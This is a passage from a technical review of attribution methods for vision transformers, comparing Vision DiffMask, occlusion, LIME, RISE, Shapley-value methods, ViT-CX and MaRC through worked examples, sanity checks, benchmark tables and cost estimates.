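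*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposes an alternative called ROAD, for "remove and debias". It estimates removed pixels from their neighbours and adds noise, which makes the shape of the mask hard to recover. Trędowicz and colleagues used this fill in their 10% test. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring the attribution map also changes ROAR scores, and that ROAD does not remove this sensitivity. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so a comparison between Vision DiffMask's compact patches and a map of scattered pixels could partly reflect how smooth each map is.

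### Randomising the classifier

A map can look convincing without reflecting the classifier. An edge detector, for example, can outline a horse without using the classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests for this problem with a check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The check replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it cannot explain what the classifier learned. A second version trains the classifier on shuffled labels.

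*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still be uninformative. For example, a method that used the weights to generate a random pattern would pass.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran the check on 100 ImageNet photographs, randomising all the weights at once. The SEAMS masks for the trained and randomised models had an average overlap of 0.042, meaning they selected almost entirely different regions. Masks from repeated runs on a trained model overlap far more, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

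The result can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the map built into a small vision transformer still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two nearly uniform maps. For example, the maps (1.1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although their highest-scoring patches differ.

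Large masks can overlap substantially by chance. Two random masks that each keep 60% of the patches share, on average, 36% of the image and together cover 84%, giving an overlap of 0.43 (36/84). The result of a randomisation check therefore needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

The test's result also depends on how much of the network is randomised. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists versions that randomise all layers, one layer at a time, or successive layers from either end. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps hardly changed when the last three layers of a convolutional network were randomised (rank correlation close to 1). That is a warning sign, but the earlier layers still contained their learned features, and the paper notes that randomising from the output backwards has known shortcomings.

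Nalmpantis and colleagues report no randomisation check, and Vision DiffMask would easily pass the usual one, which tests whether the mask changes when the classifier's weights are randomised. If the gates are not retrained, they receive activations unlike any they trained on, so the mask will probably change whether or not it was faithful before. If the gates are retrained on the random classifier, they could remove almost every patch, because that classifier's output may barely depend on the image. The mask would then change completely.

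Randomising only the later layers would be more informative. The first two gates use only the patch embeddings, so their outputs would stay the same. If the final mask hardly changed, it would depend little on the later layers, and the gates might have learned to find objects from the patches alone. Another test is to train the gates on two working classifiers known to use different evidence, such as one that relies on the source tag and one that does not. Both would recognise the horse in a tagged photograph, but faithful masks would differ.

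## Learned masks compared with occlusion, random masking and Shapley values

Vision DiffMask trains gates to choose a mask, and MaRC searches for one by gradient descent. Other removal methods run the classifier on many altered copies of the image and turn the outputs into a score for each patch. Occlusion hides one region at a time, LIME and RISE hide random sets of regions, and Shapley values average over every combination of patches.

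The differences between these methods are easy to calculate in an invented example with two relevant patches, A and B. In the first case, either patch is enough, so the probability of "horse" is 0.95 with A, B or both visible, and 0.10 with neither. In the second, the classifier needs both patches, so the probability is 0.95 with both visible and 0.10 otherwise. In each case, v(S) is the probability of "horse" when only the patches in S are visible.

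### Occlusion and the smallest mask

The simplest form of occlusion hides one patch at a time and runs the classifier each time. The score of patch i is v(all patches) − v(all except i). A 196-patch image takes 197 runs, including one for the full image.

If either patch is enough, hiding A leaves B visible, so the probability stays at 0.95 and A scores 0, as does B when it is hidden alone. The map is blank, even though hiding both patches would lower the probability to 0.10. A larger window helps if it covers A and B together, but not if they are at opposite ends of the image. If the classifier needs both patches, each scores 0.85.

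A smallest sufficient mask keeps only one of patches A and B, chosen arbitrarily, if either is enough for the prediction, and keeps both if both are needed. MaRC would keep both in either case, because its loss also penalises evidence left outside the mask. Vision DiffMask's gates score each patch separately, so if they receive similar inputs for A and B, they have to keep both.

### LIME's linear fit

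LIME divides the image into segments, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs:

v(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ_{i in S} w_i

The weight w_i is the score of segment i. If the four combinations of showing or hiding A and B count equally, the best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.425, whether either patch is enough or the classifier needs both. The linear model fits poorly in both cases, predicting a probability of 1.16 with both patches visible when either is enough, and −0.11 with neither visible when both are needed.

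LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour near the original image, so the choice of altered images matters. If each patch stays visible 90% of the time, the weights fall to 0.085 when either patch alone is enough and rise to 0.765 when both are needed. LIME behaves more like occlusion as the altered images get closer to the full image.

### RISE's average over random masks

RISE runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked images. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, the method weights each mask by the classifier's output, adds up the weighted masks, and corrects for how often masks leave a pixel visible. A patch's score is therefore roughly the average output over the masks that keep it.

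Suppose each mask keeps each patch with probability one half. If the classifier needs only one of patches A and B, both score 0.95. An irrelevant patch scores 0.74, because A or B is often visible alongside it. Every patch gets a positive score, so only the differences between scores are informative. If the classifier needs both A and B, they score 0.53 and an irrelevant patch scores 0.31, so the difference is about 0.21 in both cases.

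### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's profit among its members. Revealing an image's patches one at a time can change the probability at each step. A patch's Shapley value is the change when that patch is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

With two patches there are only two orders. If either is enough, A adds 0.85 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.425. If both are needed, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.85 when it comes second, which again averages 0.425. For d patches the formula is

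φ_i = (1/d) · Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Dividing by this number gives every size equal weight. The values add up to the difference between the model's output on the full image and on the empty one, here 0.85. Patches that contribute equally get equal credit, and a patch that never changes the output gets none.

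| Method | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 for each | 0.85 for each |
| Smallest sufficient mask | Keeps one, arbitrarily | Keeps both |
| Smallest deletion | Removes both | Removes one, arbitrarily |
| LIME, all combinations counted equally | 0.425 for each | 0.425 for each |
| RISE, compared with an irrelevant patch | 0.21 higher for each | 0.21 higher for each |
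| Shapley values | 0.425 for each | 0.425 for each |

Shapley values identify both patches as important but don't show whether the model needs both or can use either one. Occlusion scores help distinguish these cases, because a patch with a high Shapley value and an occlusion score of 0 has a substitute elsewhere in the image.

RISE and Shapley values differ more when there are many substitutes. Suppose any one of ten patches is enough. The ten share the 0.85 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.085. A random mask that keeps half the patches hides all ten once in 1,024 draws, so about two in 2,000 masks would do so, and the whole RISE map would depend on those two runs.

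### Masks taken from the transformer's activations

Two methods for vision transformers replace random masks with patterns from the classifier's own activations. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the patch vectors in the last transformer block, which have 768 entries each in ViT-B/16. For each entry, it collects the values from all the vectors into a 14 by 14 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to between 0 and 1. This produces 768 masks, most of them nearly alike. Averaging similar masks reduces them to about 63 per image.

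Each mask gets a score from the classifier's output on the masked image. One mask hid a goldfish and kept the background, yet the classifier gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the black area had the outline of a fish. Adding noise to the hidden area lowered the probability to 0.005. This supports the earlier concern that a frozen classifier can respond to the shape of a mask.

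ViT-CX therefore adds noise, and compensates for the harm that the noise does by itself:

score = f(masked image + noise) + [f(image) − f(image + noise)]

Here f is the probability of the class, and the noise is strongest where the mask hides the most. For the goldfish mask, the score is 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012.

ViT-CX makes its map by adding up the masks, weighted by their scores, and dividing each pixel's total by the amount of mask covering it. Without the division, a pixel could score highly just by being in many masks. The problem is worst when nearly every mask preserves the prediction. For 20.95% of ImageNet's validation images, the average mask score on ViT-B/16 was above 0.9. Xie and colleagues attribute this to overdetermination, meaning that several small parts of the image are each enough for the prediction. Cases like the two-patch example with substitutes may therefore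 be fairly common. But the masks are soft and can leave much of an image partly visible, so the percentage doesn't measure how many images have separate patches that are each sufficient.

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, use the activations from every layer and drop tokens instead of painting over pixels:

1. Collect the patch activations from all layers and group them into 1,024 patterns.
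2. For each pattern, keep the 98 patches with the highest values and delete the other 98 tokens.
3. Run the transformer on the remaining tokens and record the probability of the class.
4. Score each patch by the average probability over the runs that included it.

This method is RISE with chosen masks instead of random ones, and no fill. Patches with similar activations tend to stay or disappear together, which should help with substitutes, because a chosen mask is more likely than a random one to hide all ten patches in the earlier example at once.

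Both papers tested versions of DeiT-Base, a vision transformer with an extra token for learning from a teacher model, on 5,000 ImageNet images. In the table, lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. The figures from Englebert and colleagues use the average colour as the fill.

| | Deletion, Xie | Insertion, Xie | Deletion, Englebert | Insertion, Englebert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
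| Transformer Input Sampling | | | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| ViT-CX | 0.211 | 0.802 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.366 | 0.759 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.380 | 0.801 | | |

Each paper's own method came out ahead of the other removal methods. On insertion, ViT-CX beat RISE in one paper and lost to it in the other, so small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. In Xie and colleagues' test, occlusion nearly tied with ViT-CX on insertion but was the worst of the three on deletion. This is expected if images contain substitute patches, because occlusion can find enough good patches to restore a prediction but misses others that preserve it when the test removes the top-ranked ones.

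### MaRC against occlusion

Brinner and Zarrieß compared MaRC with occlusion and nine other methods on ViT-B/16, using 500 ImageNet images. They kept or removed the top 5% of the image, increasing the share in 5% steps up to 95%, and averaged the change in the correct class's probability. They repeated this with white, black, average-colour and blurred fills. Their occlusion window was a ninth of the image size and moved in steps of a fifty-sixth.

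| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Occlusion | 0.194 | 0.486 |
| Transition attention maps | 0.146 | 0.658 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.261 | 0.641 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.176 | 0.608 |

MaRC had the best sufficiency score of all 11 methods and also beat occlusion on comprehensiveness. Occlusion ranked sixth on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, so it again did worst when the test removed the important parts.

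MaRC's success is less impressive than it looks because its loss rewards a high probability on the kept part and a low probability on the rest, which are close to the two quantities in the table. The test still adds something, since it ranks pixels at 19 levels and uses three fills that MaRC didn't use when fitting masks for this model. Brinner and Zarrieß raise a similar objection to a Shapley sampling method that beat MaRC on film reviews, in both sufficiency (−0.015 against 0.028) and comprehensiveness (0.728 against 0.518). They call this result unsurprising because the method adds words one by one and measures the change in output, much as the test does.

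Even with this advantage, four methods beat MaRC on comprehensiveness. Transition attention maps, which combine attention weights with integrated gradients, were almost as good as MaRC on sufficiency and clearly better on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß note that integrated gradients, which also scored well, often picks individual pixels all over the image, and that removing such pixels quickly lowers the classifier's confidence. MaRC's smoothness terms discourage such scattered masks. Englebert and colleagues show the same effect with a photograph of a bird. After 50 steps of deletion with integrated gradients, the class score had fallen quickly, but a person could still recognise the bird.

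### A network that predicts Shapley values

Exact Shapley values for 196 patches would require 2^196 masked images. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, fits a linear model, as LIME does, but forces the scores to add up to v(all) − v(none) and gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly complete images. The sets of size 1 together get about 49 times as much weight as the sets of size 98. With this constraint and weighting, a fit to all 2^196 images would give the exact Shapley values.

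Covert and colleagues trained a network to predict the solution, in a method called ViT Shapley. Like Vision DiffMask, it produces amortised explanations. The explainer is a second vision transformer that starts from the classifier's surrogate model and outputs one value for every patch and class. For a random set S of visible patches, training minimises

[v(S) − v(none) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i]²

where v comes from the surrogate. A final step spreads any error in the total equally over the patches, so that the values add up correctly. For the two-patch example in which either is enough, the sets to fit are A alone and B alone. Both call for a value of 0.85, but the values have to add up to 0.85 in total. The best compromise is 0.425 for each, which is the exact Shapley value, and training finds it without ever receiving a correct answer. Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer's average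 error shrinks to zero as its loss approaches the lowest possible value.

They trained separate explainers for ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints) and pet photos covering 37 breeds. The table compares ViT Shapley with RISE, occlusion of one patch at a time, and random rankings.

| | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | X-ray insertion | X-ray deletion | Pets insertion | Pets deletion |
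|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.946 | 0.505 |
| Occlusion | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.653 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

ViT Shapley leads by a wide margin on deletion, but by little or nothing on insertion. On ImageNette, occlusion is barely better than a random ranking at deletion. The dataset has only ten classes and its objects are large, so the classifier can lose most of an image before its prediction fails.

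Part of ViT Shapley's lead may come from the test, which removes patches with attention masking and the surrogate, as in ViT Shapley's training. RISE and occlusion instead compute their scores by setting pixels to zero. Covert and colleagues also ran a version of ROAR, in which several other methods did better than ViT Shapley on deletion. They attribute this to ROAR's known weakness, that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley led again when few patches were deleted.

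Shapley values can also be negative, which is useful for explaining why a classifier did not choose a class. For the incorrect classes on ImageNette, Covert and colleagues measured how well the total score of a hidden set of patches predicted the fall in the class's probability. The correlation was 0.672 for ViT Shapley and −0.681 for RISE. RISE's correlation is probably negative because its scores are all positive, so they always predict a fall, while hiding part of a horse usually makes "cow" more probable. A mask with values from 0 to 1 has the same limitation, because it can keep or remove a patch but can't mark it as evidence against a class.

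ViT Shapley's learned values are only approximate. On 100 ImageNette images, they had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with almost exact Shapley values for the correct class. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the classifier per image to be as accurate, or about 40,000 with a more efficient sampling scheme. When run until its estimates converged, KernelSHAP had a lower (better) deletion score than ViT Shapley, 0.589 compared with 0.691, so amortisation reduced accuracy here.

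### The comparison with Vision DiffMask

Nalmpantis and colleagues do not compare Vision DiffMask with occlusion or any random-masking method, so its lead in the combined CIFAR-10 score doesn't show that training gates works better than simply hiding patches.

A later benchmark, by Nishankar and colleagues (August 2026), also leaves out learned masks, though its 13 methods include occlusion, RISE and LIME. On ViT-B/16, RISE and occlusion scored highest on one faithfulness measure (0.089 and 0.079), while LIME scored −0.051. Across all eight networks, however, the differences on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score, so patches that count against a class look the same as patches that support it.

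*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving ViT Shapley out of its ImageNet comparisons. The first is that the explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes, for which it would have to output 196,000 values per image. Vision DiffMask needs only 196, because one mask covers the whole list of class probabilities. The second is ViT Shapley's low faithfulness score on ImageNette, 0.294, which equals the difference between the insertion and deletion scores in the table above. This reason is less convincing, because ImageNette is an easier ten-class task on which even poor rankings preserve the prediction for a long time, so its scores aren't comparable with the paper's own ImageNet results.

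The separate studies can't be linked through a method they share either, because the ranking of shared methods changes between them. In Englebert and colleagues' tests on ViT-Base, RISE has a slightly higher insertion score minus deletion score than the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (0.30 against 0.28). In Covert and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, RISE has the lower score (0.117 against 0.188). A useful experiment would run Vision DiffMask, RISE and occlusion on the same frozen classifier and test all three by dropping tokens, which none of them does to compute its scores.

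The comparison should also include other trained explainers. *Learning to Explain* (2023) describes LTX, which is unrelated to the L2X method discussed earlier. LTX applies the same small network to each of the 196 patch tokens and gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. Comparing LTX with Vision DiffMask could help show whether Vision DiffMask's 14 gates at different depths are worth the added complexity.

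### Many runs now or many hours first

The methods differ enormously in cost. The times below come from different computers and should be read as rough magnitudes.

| Method | Work for each image | Time for each image | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 197 runs | 0.8 seconds | None |
| ViT-CX | About 63 masks, with two runs each | About 1 second | None |
| Transformer Input Sampling | 1,024 runs on half the tokens | Not reported | None |
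| RISE | 2,000 runs | 8 seconds | None |
| MaRC | Hundreds of forward and backward passes | About 1 minute | None |
| KernelSHAP, until it settles | 300,000 to 1.2 million runs | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |
| ViT Shapley | One run of the explainer | 0.01 seconds | 19 hours for ImageNette, 60 for X-rays |
| Vision DiffMask | One run of the classifier and the gates | Not reported | 10 hours for CIFAR-10, 18 for ImageNet |

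Running time depends on the settings as much as on the choice of method. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion took 11 seconds per image and RISE took 0.67 seconds, the reverse of the order in the table. Occlusion needs far more model runs when its window slides across the image in small steps than when it hides each patch once, and RISE is much faster when many masked images are processed together. Englebert and colleagues report that Transformer Input Sampling can also give good results with fewer runs, using as few as 128 masks.

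Training an explainer saves time only if there are enough images to explain. At the times in the table, ViT Shapley's 19 hours of training would be enough to explain about 8,300 images with RISE, but only 38 with KernelSHAP at its fastest. The 19 hours also exclude fine-tuning the surrogate. Occlusion or ViT-CX is faster for a few photographs, while an audit of 50,000 images justifies training an explainer.

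### Choosing a method by the question

In the photograph of a horse with a source tag, either cue is enough for the model to predict "horse", and which method to use depends on the question. Occlusion tests whether cropping out the tag would change the prediction. A smallest sufficient mask can show whether the tag could produce the prediction by itself. For finding all the evidence for "horse", a mask that also leaves the rest of the image uninformative, such as MaRC's, is a better choice.

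Shapley values are best for dividing credit. If we treat the tag and the horse as two large regions and use the invented probabilities from earlier, the tag gets 0.445 and the horse gets 0.435, so both cues stay in the explanation. Shapley values are also best for finding evidence against a class.

Access to the model can also determine which method to use. Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs, so an outside auditor can use them on a system that accepts images and returns probabilities. MaRC needs gradients, and ViT-CX, Transformer Input Sampling and Vision DiffMask need internal activations. Unlike the other methods, Vision DiffMask could indicate how early in the network the activations contain enough information to identify a patch as dispensable, if training made its gates comparable across layers.
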